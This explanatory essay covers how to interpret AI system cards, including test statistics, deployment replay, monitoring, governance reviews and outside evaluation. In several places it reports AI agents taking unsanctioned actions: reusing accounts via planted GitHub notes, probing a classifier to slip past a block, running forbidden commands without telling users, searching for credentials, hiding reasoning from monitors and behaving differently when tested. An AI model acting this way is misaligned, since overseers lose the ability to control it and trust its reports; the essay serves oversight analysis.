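The 8% is an average over seven models with very different records. AISI reports that 43 runs used Mythos 5 and 35 used GPT-5.6 Sol, and that all of Sol's unsanctioned actions came from a single run. The other figures in the table are calculated from these.

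| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models combined | 44 | 0 | 0% | up to 7% (rule of three) |
| All models | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5% to 14% |

If AISI had used Mythos 5 in every run, the same rate would have produced about 26 such runs instead of 10. The 8% therefore depends on the mix of models AISI chose.

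The intervals are also too narrow, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 unsanctioned actions to a sustained line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent, so the nine Mythos 5 runs provide less evidence than nine independent cases of misbehaviour would.

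Even a perfect interval around the 8% would apply only to this set-up. The test conditions were deliberately permissive, and a mistake in some prompts led agents to believe that they couldn't solve the task within the rules. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts. The 8% is useful for planning a repeat of the exercise, but it doesn't estimate how often customers will encounter the behaviour.

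### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three doesn't account for how close each trial came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this information to predict failures that a small test doesn't find. A model's answers vary, so a prompt that it refuses on the first attempt may work on the thousandth. In the paper, a prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the behaviour. A large deployment will include some prompts with much higher elicitation probabilities than any in the test, and the aim is to predict how high those probabilities will be.

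1. Take a sample of, say, 1,000 prompts and measure the elicitation probability p of each, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts roughly a straight line for many kinds of data.
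4. Extend the line to rarer prompts than any in the sample.

A straight line here means that −ln p for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts works once in 10,000 attempts and the worst of 1,000 works once in 1,000. Then −ln p has gone from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Applying the same factor twice more gives 3.9 for the worst of 100,000 prompts, which is a success rate of about 2%. (These numbers are invented, and the real method fits a line to ten points instead of two.)

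Jones and colleagues tested this on prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They had another model generate 100,000 prompts per substance so they could compare their forecasts with what happened. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. A tenfold error is large if a developer is close to a decision boundary, but small enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-hundred risk.

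These forecasts are too low when the tests miss harmful answers. For most of the tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, so the same instructions in other words counted as harmless. A forecast can be accurate for that sentence and still understate the danger. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, they sampled full answers and looked for a telltale keyword. They correctly forecast whether the worst prompt would produce that keyword more than half the time in 75% of cases.

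A change of users is a bigger problem, because the method assumes that people will write the same sort of prompts as those in the sample. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when the prompts differ, and they acknowledge that real attackers may adapt to the model. If attackers' prompts get better, the forecast will again be too low. The tests also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, while a popular model handles billions of queries.

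### Replaying real conversations

Instead of inventing prompts, developers can test a new model on conversations that people have already had with an old one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) keep a conversation up to a user's message, remove the old model's reply and have the unreleased model write a new one. They then use a grader model to look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies. After the release, they run the same grader on real traffic to check their forecasts.

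OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were too high or too low by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would therefore be 15 or 6.7. Some errors were much larger. The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later found 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

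To be useful, replay must also be more accurate than a much simpler forecast, that the new model will behave like the last one. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average. The real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and replay was more accurate in eight of those. Replay is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also when a developer most needs a warning, but nobody knows in advance in which categories this will happen.

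Williams and colleagues' ChatGPT study covered only part of ChatGPT's use. It excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data. The method also can't measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI.

A close match between the forecast and the rate measured after release doesn't show that the grader is accurate. If the grader misses half of all failures both before and after release, the two rates can match exactly while the true rate is twice as high.

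### The Codex replay

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redid the final turn of every task. Another model simulated the responses from files, websites and other tools, so that neither Astra nor Sol could damage a live system. A monitor then graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Severity 4 covers behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan.

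OpenAI reports that Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 and Sol received 73. Astra's rate was 0.063% (95% interval about 0.04% to 0.09%), and Sol's was 0.135%. Neither model received a flag at severity 4. These tasks are close enough to a random sample of eligible work for the rule of three to be useful, and it gives an upper bound of about one in 18,000 for severity 4 behaviour that the monitor can recognise.

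The comparison between the models depends on the monitor catching a similar share of failures from each. OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the models' chains of thought, and it says Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. If the monitor caught Astra's failures at less than 47% of the rate at which it caught Sol's (34 divided by 73), Astra would be the worse model. That would be a large difference for actions like deleting data, which are often visible without the reasoning. Astra is therefore probably better than Sol on these tasks, but its advantage may be smaller than the difference in flags. Although Astra had fewer flags in total, it got more than Sol for searching for credentials.

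The simulation wasn't perfectly realistic either. When a judge model was asked which of two versions of a task was real, it chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, though that traffic came from a mixture of models. If Astra behaves better when it suspects a test, the replay will underestimate how often it fails.

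OpenAI treats the result mainly as evidence about internal use, because people outside the company have different tasks and tools. A replay also can't capture how people change their habits when they get a better model. If they trust Astra with longer jobs and wider permissions than they gave earlier models, it will have more opportunities to overstep than the replay includes.

### Monitoring actual use

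Monitoring avoids the problems of simulation by looking at what a model does in real work. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Opus 5, it found attempts to get round restrictions in under 0.01% of completions (individual model responses). In one case, a classifier had wrongly blocked a code change, and an early snapshot ran the classifier itself to find out which part of its text to alter. In another, a near-final version used a forbidden command to fetch a web page and didn't tell the user. Anthropic gives a separate figure, also below 0.01%, for answers that seriously misrepresented how the model had reached them.

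Even 0.01% would be 10,000 cases in 100 million completions, and these rates cover only the cases the monitoring caught. Anthropic doesn't give an error rate for its detector alongside them. If the detector caught one case in ten, the true rate could be as high as 0.1%. Misleading answers are probably harder to catch than forbidden commands, because a command leaves a record while a made-up explanation may look ordinary. The monitoring found no sandbagging, but readers can't calculate an upper bound on its rate without the number of completions and the share of sandbagging that the monitor would catch.

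The monitored traffic differs from customers' use of the released product. It is Anthropic's internal traffic, including some test transcripts, and it covers earlier snapshots as well as the final model. The tests may raise the measured rate, since several of the reported cases came from evaluations in which the model was trying to get past a restriction. But the rate could also be higher among customers than among Anthropic's staff, because customers may connect the model to tools the staff don't use or deliberately try to misuse it.

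Monitoring after release removes most of this mismatch. OpenAI now monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, so it can measure how often a behaviour occurs among actual users. It can also see the rate change when customers adopt a new tool or start sharing a jailbreak. The monitor will still miss some failures, and the developer gets this estimate only after it has decided to release the model.

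## What does an internal governance review show?

A few people inside the company have to approve a release in a governance review before anyone can monitor it. A system card usually reports their verdict in a few sentences, so readers need to find out elsewhere who the reviewers were, what they looked at and whether they could realistically have refused.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) describes the company's review process. Staff run automated tests on each model the framework covers. Every test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical capability. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper research, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. If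 the model has crossed one, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists how severe harm could occur, the protections against each route to harm, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or propose stronger safeguards or different release conditions.

The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. OpenAI says the group can't "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, for renewable one-year terms.

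The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse them. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee, its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it would examine. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* describes the committee's conversion into an independent one under Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, who worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government.

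OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It gives no figure for how small the remaining risk must be. ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that without a stated level of assurance, this "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, covers much smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. Approval under one framework therefore doesn't show quite the same thing as approval under the other.

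For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each risk category and its reasoning for deploying, with redactions where necessary. It keeps an internal record of the advisory group's decisions and reasons. Employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, but the framework gives outsiders no such right.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force when Claude Opus 5 came out requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Internal experts draft the report, and colleagues criticise it. The draft and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and settle any development or release plans that depend on it. Between reports, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves individual releases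 where the policy requires it.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve the Risk Report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

Anthropic's criterion is whether the benefits justify the risks, and it publishes its reasoning. It must acknowledge every redaction, and at least 200 employees see the full text. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, write that no other frontier developer gives such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed.

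Google DeepMind assigns the release decision to committees. Under the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, staff must write a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) once a model reaches a "critical capability level", the company's term for a capability threshold. The model can go to general release only after a corporate governance body finds the case adequate. The framework names councils that may take part in these reviews, but doesn't list their members or explain how they vote. Google's model cards report test results against the thresholds, so readers see part of the evidence but very little of the deliberation.

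### Four separate claims

When a company reports that its review approved a model, a reader might take this to mean any of four things:

1. A review took place.
2. Its design was suitable.
3. The company carried it out as designed.
4. Its decision was right.

Evidence that a company followed its review procedure perfectly doesn't automatically show that the procedure was good. Even if it was, the company can still reach the wrong answer.

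Auditors already distinguish between whether a control is well designed and whether it works in practice. SOC 2 is a common type of audit report on how a company protects the systems and data its customers rely on. A Type 1 report covers whether the company's controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. Suppose a company requires two people to approve any access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. For a Type 1 report, an auditor examines the rule and the system that is supposed to enforce it. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also checks whether a sample of accesses from the period each had two approvals.

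OpenAI lists Type 2 audits among the checks on its security controls, but it lists none for the Safety Advisory Group's work. A clean SOC 2 report would therefore be evidence that OpenAI guards its weights as it says, but not that its release reviews follow the Preparedness Framework.

Readers mostly have to take the company's word that a review took place, so its exact wording matters. OpenAI's statement that determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group doesn't establish that the group reviewed any particular determination.

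Claims about design are the easiest to check because the policies are public. For example, readers can see that OpenAI's advisers can't block a release, and decide whether that is acceptable given that the board can reverse a release.

Evidence of how governance rules work in practice is scarcer. The most useful example is Anthropic's review of its first year under its own rules, which appears on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had replaced the autonomy tasks the policy specified. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, staff hadn't designed the tests to establish the safety margin the policy required.

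Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe. The admissions are fairly credible because they are unflattering, though Anthropic decided what to look for. The weak elicitation was the most serious lapse, because it can make a dangerous model look harmless. Anthropic now commissions a roughly annual outside check of whether it followed its main procedures. This is close to a Type 2 report, but it expressly excludes "substantive outcomes".

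Nothing in a SOC 2 report corresponds to the claim that the decision was right. Outcomes provide some evidence, but not much when the feared harm is rare. If a company released 20 models without a catastrophe, and the releases were comparable and independent, the 95% upper bound on the chance of catastrophe per release would still be about 14%. Checking whether the reasons for a decision hold up against new evidence is more informative. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic must discuss whether some of its earlier decisions to use models internally still look reasonable. OpenAI must document the conditions under which its justification for accepting a risk might no longer hold. These conditions would be a useful test if readers could see them.

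### When checking becomes a ritual

*The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting scholar Michael Power, is the classic account of how reviews can reassure people without checking very much. Power examined the spread of auditing through British institutions in the 1980s and 1990s. He argued that auditors often inspected an organisation's systems of control instead of the work those systems were supposed to control. An organisation could then satisfy auditors with good procedures and records even if its work was poor.

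Power described two ways this goes wrong. In "decoupling", an organisation keeps the checking separate from its real work, so the checking changes nothing. In "colonisation", people reshape the work around whatever the auditors can measure.

Anthropic's first policy seems to have caused some colonisation. It required comprehensive evaluations every three months. The company later concluded that this had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods, and it extended the interval to six months. Judging the quality of an evaluation takes expertise that checking its date does not. An auditor who checked only the dates would have recorded the three-day delay and missed the poor elicitation.

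Decoupling would be much harder to spot from outside, because a review that changes nothing can produce the same documents as one that affects decisions. Power's argument doesn't show that AI companies' reviews change nothing. Writing a Safeguards Report forces somebody to list the ways a model could cause a disaster, and a colleague may notice that one is missing. But a reader needs some evidence that the review affected decisions, as well as evidence that it took place.

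### How much information an approval carries

Suppose that 10% of the models that reach a review are unsafe to release. If the review approves a share s of the safe models and a share u of the unsafe ones, the chance that an approved model is unsafe is

0.1u / (0.1u + 0.9s)

The table compares a lenient review with a strict one, using invented rates.

| | Lenient review | Strict review |
|---|---|---|
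| Safe models approved | 99% | 95% |
| Unsafe models approved | 90% | 20% |
| Chance that an approved model is unsafe | 9.2% | 2.3% |
| Chance that a refused model is unsafe | 53% | 64% |
| Share of all models refused | 1.9% | 12.5% |
| Chance of no refusals in 20 reviews | 68% | 7% |

Approval by the lenient review lowers the risk only slightly, from 10% to 9.2%, while approval by the strict review cuts it by more than three-quarters. Both companies could truthfully use the same sentence to report the approval in their system cards.

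The strict review also rejects five times as many safe models, and each of those rejections costs the company money. Commercial pressure will therefore tend to make a review more lenient unless something counteracts it.

Outsiders rarely know a review's approval rates for safe and unsafe models, but they can sometimes count refusals. If a reader initially thinks a company's review is equally likely to be lenient or strict, with the rates in the table, 20 approvals in a row raise the chance that it's lenient to about 91%. A single refusal offsets about 16 approvals, because the strict review refuses models 6.6 times as often as the lenient one.

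This inference is weaker if staff know that a review is strict, because they may fix problems before submitting a model. If only 1% of submitted models were unsafe, the strict review would have a 31% chance of approving 20 in a row. A perfect record of approvals is a reason for doubt, but it doesn't prove that the review is a formality.

An approval also adds less when readers have already seen the evidence behind it. If reviewers only compare scores with published pass marks, anyone can do the same. Readers learn something new from the approval only if the reviewers had confidential evidence or understood the public evidence better than readers do.

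### What outsiders can observe

The strongest evidence that a review is strict is that it has blocked a release, but system cards rarely show this because companies rarely publish them for models they refuse to release. Changes that reviewers required before approving a model are also evidence of strictness, if the company reports what it would otherwise have released.

Criteria are stronger evidence when the company sets them before seeing the results. OpenAI sets its indicative thresholds in advance, but its advisory group bases the final determination on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Anthropic moved away from prespecified tests in 2024 because they could miss new risks or be too cautious. Both companies have good reason to allow some judgement, since a rigid pass mark can be wrong. But the more judgement reviewers use, the more easily they can reach the answer their employer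 wants.

OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. To do so, OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the rival and find that overall risk doesn't meaningfully rise. So even a written criterion may depend on what competitors do.

Published dissent would help readers tell an easy approval from a close one. Anthropic sends internal criticism of its Risk Reports to the decision-makers, and later to the board and the trust. OpenAI documents its advisory group's reasoning. Neither company commits to publishing the objections, so an outsider can't distinguish unanimous support from a decision that half the experts opposed.

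The time allowed for a review is also hard to determine. Neither company's policy sets a minimum number of days between the final test results and a release decision. Anthropic does ask any external reviewers of a Risk Report to comment within 30 days, which suggests it has some idea of how long a careful reading takes.

The companies' policies partly show how independent their reviewers are. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases, interprets the policy, helps propose changes to it and is one of the people who receive reports that staff have broken it. The policy partly offsets this concentration of power by giving staff other people to report to, including a board member when the complaint is about the officer, and by protecting staff from retaliation. OpenAI's executives appoint their own advisers, so its board committee matters more as a check.

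### Two models that companies held back

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a third-party summary, the policy's requirements didn't drive this decision. Anthropic made a separate judgement about the danger of the model's hacking abilities.

The decision is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up a general release for safety. It's much weaker evidence that the formal review is strict, because the refusal didn't come from the policy. It also exposes a gap in the policy, whose thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but not hacking. Williams and Freund note that the February 2026 rewrite removed the remaining references to cyber operations. A model could therefore stay below every threshold, and Anthropic could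 still consider it too dangerous to release.

The company used its discretion cautiously in this case, but that gives readers little assurance that it will do so again. A company that withholds a model voluntarily can change its mind without breaking or amending any rule.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to a case of a company refusing a release because of a review. Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped a public release planned for October after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests. Shelving a flagship model weeks before its release is expensive, so the decision is better evidence that OpenAI takes safety seriously than statements saying it does.

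One such refusal should noticeably raise a reader's estimate of how strict OpenAI's reviews are, by the arithmetic above, but the size of the increase depends on who made the decision. The same process might block the next unsafe model if the Safety Advisory Group recommended the refusal under the usual criteria. If executives instead stepped in because that summer's security incidents had made a release look reckless, they might decide differently in a year with fewer incidents. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after the report, so the refusal only delayed the Astra line.

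### A threshold that moved

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, which is a test case for whether a company keeps its criteria when they become inconvenient. Earlier versions required safeguards for stronger models, and the company described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without them.

One of the old thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to make an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a misaligned model and explaining how it had reduced them. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It admitted that this ability was becoming hard to rule out with confidence, and that ruling it out took judgements "more subjective than we would like". It published a report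 on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold and kept a much higher one for automated research. Anthropic also turned some of its commitments into recommendations for the industry and dropped the implied promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low.

Anthropic's main argument was that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones could set the pace. Williams and Freund explain another of its reasons. Crossing a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. If that incentive affected reviewers at all, it made them more likely to pass a model that should have failed, so readers should give the company's earlier "not crossed" determinations somewhat less weight. The new policy weakens the incentive, but only because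 less now depends on whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The rewrite angered people who had taken the old policy as binding. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who led the work on the new version, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if rivals didn't match them. But he accepts that readers could easily think the policy was a binding promise to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his piece recalls Anthropic employees describing the policy as exactly that kind of explicit commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi says the company broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions.

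Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, but came to prefer an honest statement of what Anthropic would do over a promise it probably wouldn't keep. They value the new Risk Reports, though they warn that the company is still "grading its own homework". That seems a fair judgement of the policy as a whole. The rewrite shows that a written threshold constrains a company only until the company changes it. It doesn't show that Anthropic wrongly approved any model, and the company kept its existing protections.

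On 8 July, sixteen days before the Opus 5 card came out, Anthropic changed its test for automated research again. Under the new wording, a model doesn't cross the threshold if other factors keep the overall pace of progress steady, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which would show up as acceleration. This is a sensible aim, and the company logs each change in public. But staff had probably done much of their testing of Opus 5 before the wording was final, so readers can't assume Anthropic set the criterion before seeing the evidence.

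### A dispute over one phrase

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes this as a precaution, taken without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that the company had broken its own framework. Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had released the model without the required safeguards against misalignment, such as protections against a model deceiving people or hiding its abilities. California's law bars developers from making misleading statements about their compliance, so the alleged breach could have legal consequences as well as harm OpenAI's reputation.

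OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". According to Fortune, the company said it needs the extra safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to take a long series of actions without human direction. It had included this clarification in the safety report it published with the model.

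The framework's text fits the Midas Project's reading better. In its table of thresholds, the safeguards entry for High cyber capability requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment and sets no condition about autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in a different column, which describes the risks. Another passage calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any tracked category.

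OpenAI's reading makes practical sense, since a model that can't act alone for long is less likely to escape control. But it justifies the release only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, which the framework lists as an area still under research. The allegation, which is not a legal finding, shows how hard it is to establish that a company carried out a review as designed when the company also decides what the design means. OpenAI would have a stronger defence if it had published its interpretation before it had a model to release.

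A similar argument followed in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes outside critics, including the Midas Project's founder, who thought a model OpenAI was using internally already met the definition of Critical cyber capability. If it did, the 2025 framework would have required OpenAI to halt further development until it specified adequate safeguards.

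On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Telling the public within a day counts in OpenAI's favour. But outsiders can't judge whether it should have reached the same conclusion about the earlier model in July without the advisory group's record of what it considered and when, which OpenAI keeps internal.

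## What does outside testing or review add?

Someone outside OpenAI with access to that record could have checked whether the company judged its models by the same standard in July as in August. Outsiders can run their own tests on a model, check the reasoning in the developer's assessment, or audit whether the developer followed its procedures. System cards may use "external assessment" for any of these, but each addresses a different weakness in the developer's own evidence.

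| Service | Weakness it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Running tests | The company's methods may be too narrow, or its staff may stop looking too early | Whether the outsider had the right snapshot and enough time |
| Checking the reasoning | The people who wrote the argument work for the company that wants to release the model | Whether the evidence behind the argument is accurate and complete |
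| Auditing procedures | Readers can't verify that the company did what it describes | Whether the procedures were any good |

### Measurements that depend on promises

METR tested GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. It could measure how well the model did on its tasks but couldn't see whether OpenAI had trained the model in a way that made the results misleading, so it sent OpenAI a list of questions. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls this list an "assurance checklist" and says that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident in its measurements. Readers couldn't judge the answers in detail because the published report left out the checklist's specific wording. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, wrote on LessWrong that none of the redactions affected the conclusions.

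Three months later, METR published a summary of the answers it got about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. It wanted to know whether another six months of development could produce a model able to speed up AI research more than tenfold, or to survive on its own by acquiring money and computers. METR argued as follows:

1. The model's 50% time horizon is about 2 hours 40 minutes (95% interval 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes).
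2. If OpenAI's models keep improving at the usual rate, the worst case for April 2026 is about 13 hours 25 minutes. Other reasonable ways of extending the trend mostly stay below 20 hours.
3. A model with a 20-hour horizon still couldn't do either of the dangerous things.
4. Therefore, the risk from six more months of ordinary progress is very low.

The first step assumes that OpenAI hadn't suppressed the relevant abilities and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. The second relies partly on confidential information from OpenAI. METR also read the model's reasoning in 81 transcripts and found no sign of sandbagging, but that would mean little if training had taught the model to hide such reasoning. OpenAI answered that it had put no direct pressure on the model to hide it. METR assumed that all of OpenAI's answers were true without verifying them, so its conclusion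 depends on the company's account of its own procedures.

METR could test some of the assumptions itself. For example, it tried OpenAI's own Codex harness, and the model did worse than in METR's. Where METR couldn't test an assumption, a company's written answers about its training are still better than none, because a leak or later investigation may expose a specific false answer.

The results so far are consistent with the forecast. METR measured 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, which is below the worst case it had given for April. Because Sol cheated, this supports the forecast only mildly.

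### Too little time, or the wrong snapshot

METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took two weeks, much of it spent on versions that did not count toward the final evaluation. METR received snapshots on 4 and 7 November, and on 11 November OpenAI told it that the second was final. The next day, OpenAI said that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun the tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later.

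Outside testers also depend on the developer to tell them which snapshot represents the model customers will get. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* carefully describes the version tested as "stated to be the representative launch candidate".

Sometimes a tester runs out of time before it can conclude anything. In February 2026, Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's card for the model, Claude made so many remarks about being tested during Apollo's early tests that Apollo didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time to develop. That is neither a pass nor a fail, but if the card had said only "Apollo tested the model before release", which is true, many readers would have been reassured.

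### When outside testers disagree

OpenAI reported slightly lower biology scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, while Sequitur Research reported large gains. This conflict doesn't necessarily mean that the model held back. According to thezvi's account of the system card, the model also showed a small net gain on OpenAI's Critical-level tests, and two leading experts considered it weak overall at coming up with biological threats.

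All of these findings could be correct, because "biology" covers many abilities. A model may get better at laboratory troubleshooting without having better ideas for a weapon. The testers may also have used different prompts or budgets. It would therefore be a mistake to average their results or count how many testers were on each side.

OpenAI already treats the model as High in biology, so Sequitur's result wouldn't change that. But it does count against the claim that the model has barely improved since GPT-6 Astra. Whether it also suggests the model is closer to Critical depends on how hard Sequitur's tasks were. The two experts' low opinion of the model is some evidence that it isn't, though they may not have seen everything it can do.

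thezvi reports that AISI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier in cybersecurity, while Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. They may both be right, since a model that only matches its predecessor is still at the frontier if the predecessor was too.

The choice of measure also affects whether a test shows a difference between models. Both models took over AISI's Zero Energy network in every completed run, so success rates alone would have shown no difference, but Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the older one took longer and cost more. A single tester can also find a large change in one ability and little in another. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a sharp increase in hacking ability over GPT-5.6 Sol, but the scores for evasion were 52% and 51%.

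Even when outside testers agree, they may share the same mistake if they all tested the same snapshot using the same set-up instructions from the developer. OpenAI gave METR a guide it had written for outside assessors on setting up its Codex harness. The guide probably helps testers get good performance from the model, but an error in it could affect several supposedly independent results at once.

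### Checking the developer's argument

An outside reviewer can add a lot without running any tests. For example, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might deliberately sabotage the work it was given. Anthropic supplied an unredacted copy, and METR found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly.

METR was much less satisfied with Anthropic's argument about the danger of AI automating research, which appeared in the company's February 2026 Risk Report. In May, METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model, and METR objected to the sample size and to the wording and coarseness of the questions. It also thought the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully.

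METR had good reason to distrust the survey. METR's progress report describes an earlier randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools were making them faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how useful AI is now, but it does show that people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up at all.

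This kind of review shows that the evidence given isn't enough to accept the company's conclusion, not that the conclusion is false. Anthropic's staff could have raised the same objections internally, but readers would probably never have seen them.

A reviewer is still limited to the evidence the company shares. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring. METR had seen some of it through other projects. METR didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of the report.

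The Opus 5 card also includes a much cheaper kind of review, in which the model reviews Anthropic's assessment of it. This has almost none of the independence of an outside review, because Anthropic trained the model, chose what to show it and controlled what went into the card.

The model's approval is very weak evidence that an assessment is accurate, because a model that was hiding something would also approve an assessment that had missed it. Its criticism is more useful because people can check it. If the model points out that a summary omits a bad result, someone can look up the result, whatever the model's motives. The exercise therefore works best as proofreading. A model from another company would not be judging itself, but it would still see only what Anthropic gave it.

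### Who pays, and who can block publication

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its evaluations. It is funded by donations, although AI companies give it free access and tokens. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs the companies' cooperation. Of the 15 evaluation reports on its list, 12 were partnerships with the developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose weights anyone can download. An evaluator that angered OpenAI or Anthropic could lose the chance to test their models before release. METR still criticized the February Risk Report, which is decent evidence that this risk hasn't silenced it.

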